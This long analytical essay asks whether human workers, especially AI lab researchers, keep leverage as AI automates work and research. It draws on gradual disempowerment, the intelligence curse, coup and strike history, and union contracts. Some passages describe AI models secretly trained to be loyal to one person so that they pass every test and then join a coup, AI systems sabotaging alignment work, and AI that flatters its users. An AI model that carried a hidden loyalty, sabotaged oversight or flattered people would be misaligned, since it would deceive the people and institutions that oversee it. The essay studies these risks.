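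Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a startup that aims to automate all work, doubts that relative disempowerment is bad. In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and few people regret it. But aristocrats lost power to other people, who let most of them keep their property and the protection of the law. Disempowered people would depend on whoever replaced them to be as generous, and would have little power to insist on it.

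### A government that lives off AI

Drago and Laine compare AI with oil in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that "powerful actors", such as states and large companies, look after ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power. A government that gets its revenue from oil has less reason to educate its people. Economists call the poor growth and bad government of many such countries the resource curse. The intelligence curse would be the same loss of incentive in countries and companies that get their revenue from AI.

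Suppose a government gets $70 of every $100 in revenue from taxing people's work. A general strike that halved people's earnings would cost it about 35% of its revenue. If AI companies paid so much tax that people's work supplied only $10 of every $100, the same strike would cost it about 5%. Rich countries are a long way from this. Corporate taxes of all kinds made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, according to Drago and Laine.

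They expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, whereas AI might eventually do that work too. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to invest in their people before it does.

Oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat throughout. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise partly because rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did, bought support with hospitals and schools.

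Under that explanation, people keep some power even where the state doesn't need their labor. Drago and Laine think AI would weaken that power too, because a government with good enough surveillance and drones could find and defeat nearly any uprising. A ruler who had built hospitals out of fear of an uprising could then stop paying for them.

Norway is a more hopeful case. It had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and a free press before it found oil. By 2025 its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person, and the country was still one of the world's most democratic. Other countries that were already quite democratic when they discovered oil also seem to have avoided the usual political damage. This suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place before it.

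*The Intelligence Curse* uses the Democratic Republic of the Congo as its example of a country that stayed poor despite its minerals. One reader objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to show that institutions explain their different outcomes. That objection is fair, and it weakens the case for optimism as much as the case for pessimism. No democracy has yet had to look after its citizens without needing their work. Even Norway is an incomplete test, because oil supplies only about 30% of its government's revenue. Norwegians pay much of the rest, and they still staff the hospitals, the army and the oil platforms.

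### A coup without accomplices

In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners sent tanks into Moscow and detained President Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this kind of refusal has protected many countries, because nobody can seize a state alone. Even a general with a loyal staff needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running afterward.

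Advanced AI could remove that obstacle in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to him or her, so that military robots built on them would pass every test and then join a coup. Or a few people could get sole access to AI far better than anyone else at hacking, planning and designing weapons. A country could stop being a democracy in any of these ways while its economy still depended on millions of workers, such as nurses and electricians.

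Armies have their own reasons to automate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will come to see human operators as slow and that keeping them may look irresponsible. As an example of what could be lost, it cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov decided that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. The paper raises the question of whether an AI system controlling dangerous weapons could permit such disobedience. It suggests that each country may do best to insist that its rivals keep people in control, even if it would rather automate its own forces.

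Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, as Davidson and his co-authors want. A well-trained system might refuse more reliably than a frightened soldier. But soldiers each decide for themselves, while thousands of copies of one model would probably all make the same choice. Whoever trained the model would have a large influence on that choice.

### Is this the same power that strikers have?

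Frances Fox Piven's theory explains only part of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In her theory, people such as strikers and soldiers win concessions by deciding to withdraw cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss strikes and unions, which they expect to lose leverage as AI replaces labor. But much of the influence they describe needs no decision. Supermarkets sell food that workers can afford because workers have wages to spend, and customers don't need to organize a boycott for this to happen. Petrov had no demands and wasn't bargaining with anyone.

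Combining the two accounts shows more of what people could lose, but it can also make the loss look more certain than it is. The power Piven describes belongs to tenants, consumers, voters and soldiers as well as workers, and automation would affect each group differently. Soldiers would lose their power only if machines could fight and stand guard, and consumers would lose theirs if they ran out of money. Voters who lost their jobs to AI would still have the vote, and might have a stronger reason to use it.

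A strike works because somebody on the other side can give in. *Gradual Disempowerment* attributes much of the harm to competition, so there may be nobody who can make the concession. If a bank automates its lending because every other bank has, its staff could force it to stop, but the main effect would be to send its customers to other banks. The staff would need a law that covered all the banks, and getting one depends more on political power than on leverage over one employer.

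### Children, pensioners and dissidents

A commenter on Kulveit's essay *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* questioned whether people need leverage to be treated well, asking why modern economies support so many people who take no part in them. Children, for example, can't vote and would disrupt very little by striking, yet most societies spend a great deal on them. Another commenter replied that the people who do take part care about those who don't.

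This seems right, so not everyone needs leverage of their own. Parents and future employers give governments reasons to care about children. Pensioners have votes, savings and working relatives, and most workers expect to be old one day. But children and pensioners depend on other people who still have influence, so their treatment is weak evidence of how people would fare in a society where almost nobody has influence. People would still care about each other after automation, but they would also need the means to help.

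Care can also fail to protect people. Nazi Germany murdered more than 200,000 people with disabilities, and its propaganda presented them as a burden on everyone else. Their families often loved them but couldn't save them.

States that repress their own workers are also a problem for the argument, because they show that being needed is not enough to give people control. Slaveholders in the American South depended almost completely on the people they enslaved. Another commenter on the essay gives the example of Belarus, where huge crowds protested and workers at several state factories went on strike after Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in the 2020 election. The police arrested thousands of people, and Lukashenko stayed in power.

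Kulveit and colleagues can partly answer this, because even repressive states have needed people to run them, which sets some limit on what rulers can do. Slaveholders needed armed patrols, and Lukashenko needed police who would keep making arrests. But these cases also suggest that the people who enforce a ruler's orders can matter more than the people who produce the country's wealth. If AI replaced police and soldiers before it replaced most other workers, people could lose political power even while their labor was as valuable as before.

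### Would owning the machines be enough?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, has also written a detailed critique of the gradual disempowerment argument, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people might stop earning wages but points out that they would still own companies, land and shares. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give people the money. AI could also invest on people's behalf, so owners wouldn't have to understand the new economy to profit from it.

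However, ownership is very unequal. The poorer half of American households own roughly 2.5% of the country's household wealth, according to the Federal Reserve. If all income came from wealth and its distribution stayed the same, they would receive about 2.5% of the country's income. Davidson agrees that economic power would become much more concentrated, but he disputes the idea that people as a whole would lose it.

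Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that even today's owners would keep up. They draw on Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has argued that owning capital won't prevent disempowerment. During rapid technological change, much of the new wealth goes to companies that didn't exist before. An English landowner in 1750 could own thousands of acres and still have no stake in the cotton mills. Most people had no legal way to buy Anthropic's shares until it went public in November.

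Relying on property would also leave people more exposed to the state. People who can still work have a way to recover if they lose their savings. Without that option, people living entirely on dividends or a government payment would depend on courts and officials to keep protecting that income, and although they might vote to protect it, they couldn't strike.

### Votes, laws and AI that serves people

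The usual answer to concerns about lost wages and economic power is that governments will redistribute the gains. Kulveit calls this kind of answer a shell game, because it keeps moving the job of protecting people to a different institution. When he says the state may stop needing taxpayers, others reply that democratic culture will keep it accountable. Each answer is reasonable alone, but AI could make all these institutions less dependent on people at the same time.

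Citizens who start out with votes, wealth and a free press could also use each to defend the others. Norway's institutions seem to have reinforced one another in this way for decades. Premise 5 does not explain why the links between these sources of power should weaken people's control instead.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper by legal scholars, proposes corporations run by AI systems, partly so that the law could hold somebody responsible for what AI agents do. In response to the objection that this would hasten gradual disempowerment, it argues that AI will become a larger part of the economy anyway and that some of the remedies will have to be political. That is probably true, but it makes the proposal depend on voters still having enough power to secure those remedies.

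Formal power can outlast real power. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but the king can't choose how to spend it. Voters could end up in a similar position if AI systems drafted the laws, advised the ministers and carried out the policies. The comparison is imperfect because English monarchs noticed they were losing power. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II fled the country. People who saw their votes becoming ceremonial might fight for them too.

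Davidson imagines every citizen having an AI system that represents their political interests and tells them the truth. People who handed decisions to such systems might get more of what they wanted than they do now, since human politicians are often selfish or incompetent. He therefore objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss of control. A patient who lets a good surgeon decide how to operate hasn't lost control in any sense that matters, as long as the patient can choose another surgeon.

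AI might not serve citizens, because companies and governments build the most capable systems and decide how they behave. A ministry's AI would presumably follow the ministry's aims, and a citizen who disagreed with it would be relying on an AI made by a company that the ministry regulates. Davidson's solution could work only if people got honest AI advisers early enough to use them.

### Everyone, or almost everyone?

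Davidson mainly objects that the paper never shows how the people at the top would lose power. He argues that the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies could ask truthful AI systems what was about to happen to them, and that, with only dozens of them, they should be able to reach an agreement. If AI does what its developers intend, he guesses that everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

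Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long enough, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment. If they were aligned enough to make some progress, they could build better-aligned systems that made more. If they made little progress, they might be sabotaging the work, which would be an AI takeover of the more familiar kind, or they might have no motivation to help. He thinks people would probably notice AI systems that weren't really trying, but he accepts that slight misalignment might persist.

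Davidson does describe a version of this scenario that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 AI companies compete for customers, and people choose AI systems that flatter them and give them an advantage over their neighbors. Few want to hear that humanity as a whole is losing ground. Those who insist on honest AI use less of it and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Nobody seizes power, but more and more resources go to projects that no person values. He treats this as a possibility worth considering, not a forecast.

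This disagreement makes little difference to most workers, because someone with no influence over the government is in much the same position whether 50 people control it or no one does. It matters a great deal for deciding how to respond, since 50 people can be persuaded, sued or overthrown. But Davidson agrees that states would lose part of their incentive to serve citizens whose labor had no value, which is most of what lost leverage would have to cause for workers to lose control over society.

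### Would people just let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios leave out society's reaction. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, as the Luddites did and as Hollywood's writers did in 2023. Many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the Luddites were.

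He thinks two opposing blocs could form, one of people whose income depends on AI, from company owners to the workers who build its infrastructure, and one of people who have lost jobs or independence to it. American disputes over data centers already show signs of both, with building trades unions on one side and many local voters on the other.

Jedlička also thinks countries will diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. A worldwide and permanent loss of human influence would require very different political systems to fail in the same way. Competition between countries, especially in military matters, might make them more alike, but it hasn't led them to adopt the same labor laws or welfare states so far.

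This is a good reason to expect conflict and reversals instead of a smooth decline, but a weaker reason to expect that people would win. The movements in Jedlička's historical examples mostly involved workers whose labor somebody still needed, and the Luddites lost anyway. Kulveit and colleagues assume that governments with AI-enhanced security forces could hold off a revolution, and Jedlička objects that they barely discuss the possibility. Neither side has much evidence about how an uprising would go against automated police, which don't need sleep and can't change sides.

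Losing influence is also different from losing it permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break the path to permanent disempowerment into steps. People hand important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and then lose every realistic way to get it back. Each step needs its own argument, because people who delegate a decision may keep the right to reverse it and the ability to replace the system. Even if the handover had an 80% chance of happening, and each of the next two steps had an 80% chance of following the one before, the chance of all three would be only about 51%.

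*Gradual Disempowerment* gives good reasons to expect that people will delegate a lot to AI and lose some influence, but it explains much less about why they couldn't recover. Dependence could make recovery difficult, though not necessarily impossible, if nobody remembered how to run a power grid or a tax office without AI, for instance.

### From one workforce to a whole society

If AI agents took over all AI research next year, researchers at frontier labs would lose most of the leverage they get from being able to stop work. Nurses, electricians and police officers would keep theirs, governments would still get most of their revenue from people's work, and elections would go on as before. This would be an early case of AI replacing people's participation, but only in one small and unusual workforce. We would learn almost nothing from it about whether governments neglect citizens they don't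 need, or whether people's loss of influence in the economy spreads to politics and culture.

Government behavior would be better evidence for the general claim. The comparison with oil states would look much stronger if a country began to get most of its revenue from AI companies and then cut its spending on schools over voters' objections, and weak if it went on funding schools for decades after their graduates had stopped paying much tax.

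A lab head who wanted to give the lab's models a secret loyalty would currently need some researchers to build it and others not to notice, and any of them could refuse or tell somebody. If AI agents trained the models and other agents checked them, the lab head might need almost no one's help. A few hundred researchers would then have lost the ability to prevent something that affected everyone else.

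## Will refusal stop working before people see a need for it?

Workers can change AI development by refusing only if enough of them refuse while developers still need them. That gives a rough timing condition:

Time to agree + time to organize < time until developers have an adequate fallback

Suppose a lab's researchers need 12 months to agree that a project has to stop, and another six to organize a walkout. If AI agents will be able to continue the project without them after 24 months, the researchers have six months to spare. If the agents will be able to do it after 15 months, the walkout comes three months too late to stop the project, even if everybody joins.

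The strike also takes time. Hollywood's writers were on strike for 148 days in 2023, and a lab's AI agents would keep improving during a strike that long. But people can start organizing before they agree on what to refuse. If the researchers in the example built a union during their 12 months of argument, they could strike when the argument ended instead of six months later.

Whether a fallback is adequate depends on the demand. Suppose a walkout would cost a lab $500 million a week this year, but only $50 million a week next year. Next year the staff could still make the lab drop a contract worth $20 million a week, but they could no longer make it pause training if the pause would cost $300 million a week. So the window for refusal, the period when enough people refusing would still slow or change AI development, closes first for the demands that would slow AI the most.

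### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. In 1908, for example, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

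AI may make this dilemma worse. Car workers could still stop production decades after the harms of cars became clear, but AI researchers are building something that does their own job. The evidence that would persuade people to refuse may arrive at the same time as AI that can replace them. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before alarmed many people, but it also suggests that agents now do work the lab once needed people for. If researchers wait to refuse until AI has been shown to do research alone, their refusal will have little effect.

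Incidents can give an earlier warning, because an AI agent can do something alarming long before it can run a lab.

### Do enough people agree?

Many Americans were already uneasy about AI in 2025. Half told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But it's easy to favor slower development in a survey, and neither result shows how many people would support a strike.

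The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that the public sees OpenAI and Anthropic as makers of a consumer product and doesn't know that both companies are trying to hand over as much of their research as possible to AI, until people mostly read AI-written reports about experiments that AI systems ran. Piper is convinced that the public would try to stop this if it understood the plan. That is a guess, and people might instead stay uneasy and do nothing. The news has at least spread since Piper wrote. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) appeared on a local television station's website the day METR published its finding.

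A walkout depends more on the views of the people who could stop the work than on the public's. About a tenth of Anthropic's employees signed the July petition, whereas more than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in 2023. Worried people don't necessarily stop working, either. On September 6, OpenAI reported its progress toward automating research, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling AI an "alien mind". Pachocki warned of the risks and hoped for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*), but he still works on the technology.

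A serious incident could bring agreement much faster if people interpret it in the same way, but that is far from certain. After a summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) disputed the popular description of such events while accepting that AI poses risks.

### Three days or several years

OpenAI's staff, who all wanted one thing from one employer, needed only a weekend to organize their revolt in 2023.

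Most organizing is far slower. Bloomberg Law calculated in 2022 that new American unions took an average of 465 days to get a first contract. At that rate, a union that won recognition today would sign its first contract in mid-March 2028, the same month OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher. The technology staff of The New York Times announced their union in April 2021 and won their vote the next March, but they didn't go on strike until November 2024.

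Strikes against several employers can take even longer to plan. In 2023 the United Auto Workers set its contracts with the three big Detroit carmakers to expire at the end of April 2028, and invited other unions to choose the same date so they could all strike together. That gave the unions four and a half years to prepare.

Workers who already have a union can start a strike much faster. Hollywood's writers authorized their strike in mid-April 2023 and stopped work on May 2. AI researchers don't legally need a union or a contract to walk out, but without a union they have no strike fund and no obvious way to decide when to go back.

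Workers who want a law should allow even more time. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) reports that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced an AI bill in November 2023 and got a version through committee in 2024. In July 2026 they were preparing a new bill.

### When could a lab manage without its researchers?

Pachocki said during a livestream in the fall of 2025 that OpenAI expected to have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028, The Information reported. OpenAI says it met the first date, by its own measurements, and is making strong progress toward the second. The system it plans for 2028 would still work under human supervision.

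Several outside forecasters expect something similar to happen sooner. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Todd's projection makes nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also moved its dates earlier. In August one of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. By November, after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). A forecast that changes this much in three months is a poor basis for choosing when to strike.

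Their milestone also doesn't mark the end of researchers' leverage. The milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Suppose people alone could produce 1 unit of research a month, AI alone could produce 2, and the two together could produce 6. The company would have passed the milestone, but a walkout would still cut its output by two-thirds. Researchers' leverage depends on how much they add to what AI can do alone, and that could be large even when AI alone outperforms people alone.

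In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the technology podcast host Patel (2026) thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel bases much of this on mathematics, where AI recently solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions of its own. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because a lab mainly wants whatever makes training work better and can manage without a deep theory of it.

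His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers knew its central idea before they published the design in 2017, and one AI researcher thinks people could have combined the pieces two years earlier. Persistent agents that try many combinations might find more designs like it. But testing a training method takes more resources than checking a proof by computer, which favors people who can tell which ideas are worth testing.

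*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research institute GovAI, is less definite about the date. GovAI writes that some experts think AI research could be fully automated within the next few years. Hard-to-automate tasks and diminishing returns to research labor could slow this, but preliminary evidence suggests AI could overcome both. Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark are among the paper's many authors. In May, Clark wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that he had reluctantly come to believe AI would automate AI research from end to end. He reportedly puts the chance of this at 60% by the end of 2028.

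People who expect bottlenecks doubt that AI will do all of the work. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* discusses the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that agents can do research autonomously and still run into diminishing returns. If agents quickly find all the easy improvements, a lab may spend its next dollar on a person who can find harder ones, so people would keep their value until AI can do every step.

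The more cautious forecasters have recently underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering in the labs about twice as fast. METR estimated that Anthropic's overall pace of progress had already doubled by October 2026, which requires a much larger gain in research labor than doubling engineering speed. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, according to Mowshowitz. These underestimates are good evidence that AI can help researchers more than skeptics thought, but weaker evidence that it can replace them.

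If researchers took six months to agree and only then began to organize, they would reach a first contract around September 2028 at the average pace, after nearly all of these dates. A walkout organized in a few days could still come before all of them.

### Why 26% doesn't give a date

According to Anthropic, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. If the February share was 1%, the average increase was about 4.2 percentage points a month.

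New technologies often spread along a logistic curve instead, with growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then slows near 100%. On this curve, the ratio of work Claude leads to work it doesn't lead grows by the same factor every month. The ratio grew about 35-fold in six months, from 1:99 to 26:74, which is a factor of 1.8 a month.

| Share of work that Claude leads | Straight line | Logistic curve |
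|---|---|---|
| 50% | February 2027 | October 2026 |
| 90% | November 2027 | Early 2027 |
| 100% | February 2028 | Never quite |

Both curves fit the figures perfectly, as almost any curve with two adjustable numbers would, but they reach 90% about ten months apart. The dates also depend on the first figure. If Claude led only 0.1% of the work in February, the logistic curve reaches 90% about two months sooner. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, gives the starting point as 1% in March, which would make the straight line end three months sooner. Anthropic plans to publish these figures regularly, so the next ones should help rule out at least one curve.

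Researchers couldn't predict when they will lose their leverage even from a perfect forecast of this share. People still supervise the work Claude leads, so a lab might be unable to proceed without them even at 100%. But researchers could lose nearly all their leverage at 80% if the remaining work was unimportant or agents could do it almost as well as people. Todd's extrapolation has the same limits because it uses the same company's data. Anthropic also expects the figures to shift if labs agree to slow down.

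### Is there still a window?

Lab staff who think refusal will soon stop working can point out that labs add AI agents much faster than workers form unions. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. It can give all of them a better model at once, while organizers have to persuade colleagues one by one. If the average union needs 15 months to get a contract and Claude's share of the work can rise by 25 percentage points in six months, workers who start without a union will probably get a contract too late for refusal to work.

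Researchers may also have more leverage now than ever before. By mid-August, the typical OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is at least $1.75 million for each of the heaviest users. When one of them walks out, the lab loses the person directing all that work as well as their own labor. But leverage can fall quickly after a peak, as it does in the ten-task example, and nobody can identify a peak until it has passed.

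Others expect workers to regain leverage wherever automation stalls. OpenAI predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. A researcher who loses leverage as a programmer could regain it as one of the few people able to judge whether a new model is safe to train. But this would help people who want to slow AI only if the workers at the bottleneck wanted to slow it too, and the electricians' union currently doesn't.

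The most pessimistic view is that workers never had leverage over AI's direction, because they won't coordinate across companies and countries. Staff have made individual companies give up a contract or a donation, but to stop the whole industry from automating research, workers at every leading lab would have to refuse within the same few months, including in China, where independent unions are illegal. If staff at four out of five labs refused, the fifth lab would gain the other labs' customers and perhaps some of their researchers.

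This seems right about direct refusal, but workers might not have to stop every lab themselves. A walkout at two or three leading labs could delay the most advanced models and force governments to pay attention. It would also show lawmakers that people who know the systems were willing to give up a lot of money over the danger. It is much less certain that governments would then act together.

These views don't all conflict, since they concern different people and different demands. A programmer may be losing leverage while a senior researcher's is at its peak, and perhaps neither can stop the AI race.

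### Refuse early or wait?

Suppose a lab's researchers can manage only one large walkout. Today there might be a 20% chance that enough of them would join, and a 60% chance that the lab would then give in, so the walkout would have a 12% chance of success. In six months, with more people worried but better AI agents, the chances might be 40% and 45%, or 18% overall. In a year, after a frightening incident, they might be 60% and 15%, or 9% overall. With these invented numbers, the best of the three times to walk out is in six months.

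Real researchers can estimate the first chance by counting signatures. They know much less about the second, because managers have more information about the fallback, including the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Workers are therefore likely to notice that support is growing but miss that it can achieve less, which would tempt them to wait too long.

Acting early has risks too. If a feared harm doesn't arrive, people may ignore the next warning. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it worried about misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have treated this as a false alarm ever since. Strikers can also use up their savings or lose their jobs, as the air traffic controllers did, and then they can't refuse again when it matters more. An early strike could also make chip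 companies and builders automate sooner, though frontier labs already have strong reasons to automate.

Collingridge advised people facing his dilemma to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A two-week pause that turns out to be unnecessary delays a lab by two weeks, but a lab that hands its research to AI systems that turn out to be dangerous may not be able to take the work back. That is a good reason for workers to refuse somewhat too early rather than too late, starting with something limited, such as declining to remove people from one kind of safety check. But every small refusal shows managers where they still depend on people, and so what to automate next.

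Workers can also prepare early and refuse later. Researchers at several labs could sign a pledge that takes effect only if, say, 70% of their colleagues sign, so that nobody has to go first. They could tie the pledge to an event, such as a lab letting an AI system approve a major training run without a person. Most of the organizing would then be finished before workers agreed that refusal was needed. If the event never happened, they would have lost very little. If it did happen, they would still have to find out, and labs don't have to tell them.

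### Signs that the window is closing

A steep fall in how often agents need help would be one of the clearest signs that refusal is losing its force. If people had to step in on only a tenth of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents complete, instead of over half, a few managers could keep far more work going during a strike. Another important sign would be a report from Anthropic of fully autonomous work by Claude, especially in model training. Anthropic has so far reported none.

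Workers' leverage depends more on what kind of work AI agents do than on how much they do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its employees advance from fixing a broken export button, to investigating why a network slows down, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. AI can take over much of the fixing and investigating without reducing the leverage of the people who decide what to build. GovAI wants companies to report whether they use AI systems in high-stakes research decisions, which would help outsiders see when AI starts to take over that work too.

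Productivity figures are much less useful. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code of the same quality, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's total output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show whether a lab still needs its researchers or could soon do without them.

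Budgets and hiring may be more informative. A lab that needed people less would probably spend a growing share of its research budget on computing, hire fewer junior researchers and match rivals' offers to only a few of its staff.

Staff can also watch how much work slows when people are away. If most of a lab's researchers take the last week of December off and its experiments advance almost as fast as usual, its managers will have learned that a short strike would barely slow the work.

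## Can workers turn temporary leverage into lasting protection?

Workers who expect to lose their leverage can try to trade it for something that will protect them afterward. Companies can easily take back a raise or a promise. A law, a seat on the board or a share of the profits might last longer if someone still has the power to enforce it.

### Why a promise made under threat may not last

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) studied a similar problem in nineteenth-century Europe, where rich rulers gave the vote to poor people who were likely to tax them. They argue that the rulers did so because they feared revolution and couldn't prevent it with promises.

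Their model has a rich elite that starts with all the political power, and a poor majority that starts with none. In simplified form, each year goes like this:

1. Everyone learns whether the poor could gain from a revolution this year. Sometimes they could, for example because they have organized.
2. The elite either gives everyone the vote, which it can't take back, or keeps power and decides how much money to hand over.
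3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds and leaves the elite with nothing, but it also destroys part of the country's wealth.
4. If the poor have the vote and haven't revolted, they set the taxes.

In a year without a threat of revolution, the elite gains nothing by sharing, so it shares nothing. The poor know this, so they don't believe a promise of money every year. A believable promise would prevent the revolution, but the elite has no way to bind itself, which economists call a commitment problem.

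Suppose the elite can hand over at most $1,000 a year to each poor person, and poor voters would set taxes that gave them the same amount. A revolution would leave each of them $500 a year better off. If the poor can threaten revolt in one year out of ten, the elite's payments average $100 a year, so the poor would rather revolt. So the elite gives them the vote, which is worth $1,000 every year. If the poor can threaten revolt in eight years out of ten, the payments average $800 a year, and they accept them without getting the vote.

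The model thus implies that people who can rarely threaten their rulers may win a say in decisions, while people who can do so often may win only money. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state long before it got real democracy in 1919. In Britain, Prime Minister Earl Grey defended wider voting rights in 1831 by saying, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Acemoglu and Robinson also accept that changing values and rivalry within the elite probably played a part. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the paper, so the model's exact cutoff between the two outcomes deserves less trust than its general reasoning.

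AI researchers can now threaten to walk out repeatedly, because labs compete to hire them and pay them extremely well. But if AI agents can soon do their work, their next serious threat may be their last. A lab that promised restraint in return would have little reason to keep its promise once it no longer needed them. Google dropped its weapons pledge within seven years, even though it still needed its researchers.

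Researchers may find it harder to win a say in decisions than the poor did by threatening revolution, because a lab would usually lose only part of its progress in a walkout, whereas the elite would have lost everything in a revolution. OpenAI's staff did threaten the company's existence in 2023, but none of the directors who then joined the board represented them.

| What workers could win | Who would enforce it later | How it could fail |
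|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | The union, arbitrators and courts | The contract expires |
| Seats or votes in company decisions | The people who hold them | Other directors outvote them |
| Outside evaluators | The evaluators, by publishing what they find | The company ends their access |
| Laws | Regulators and courts | Lawmakers repeal them |
| Shares and taxes | Courts and tax authorities | The government spends the money on something else |

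### What Hollywood's AI clauses protect

Hollywood's writers got AI rules into their contract by going on strike. The day before the strike began, the studios had rejected the union's AI proposal and offered annual meetings about technology instead, according to a comparison the Writers Guild of America published at the end of the strike (WGA, 2023). After the strike, the studios agreed that AI is not a writer, that they can't require writers to use it, and that they must tell a writer when any material they supply comes from AI.

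WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains that a studio can't hand a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only a rewrite fee. The union also wanted to stop studios from training AI on its members' scripts, but it only reserved the right to argue that this was already illegal.

The AI clauses in the 2023 contract protect writers when a studio hires them, but they don't require studios to hire anyone. The contract's minimum staffing rule does more to protect jobs. Once a studio approves a series of seven to twelve episodes, it generally has to employ at least five writers, unless one person writes the whole season. Before the strike, the studios had refused even to make a counteroffer on minimum staffing.

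By 2026 the writers were in a weaker position because the industry had shrunk and their health fund was running short of money. WGA (2026), the union's summary of its new contract, shows that they kept the 2023 protections until May 2030 and secured at least $321 million more for the fund. They gained much less on AI. Studios must notify the union when they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, and discuss payment if the union asks, but they don't have to pay. The 2023 protections survived one renewal after the union had weakened, though the studios still needed writers.

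Actors, who also went on strike in 2023, won more in 2026. Under the terms in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), studios say they don't intend to give a human role to an AI-generated performer unless it adds "significant additional value". If a studio breaks the rules, the union can seek damages greater than a human actor's pay.

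The actors also limited what studios can use in place of strikers. A studio can't use an actor's digital replica during a strike if that use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Lab researchers could ask for a similar clause, but it would be hard to apply because their labs' AI agents already write code every day. An arbitrator would have to work out which tasks belonged to the strikers.

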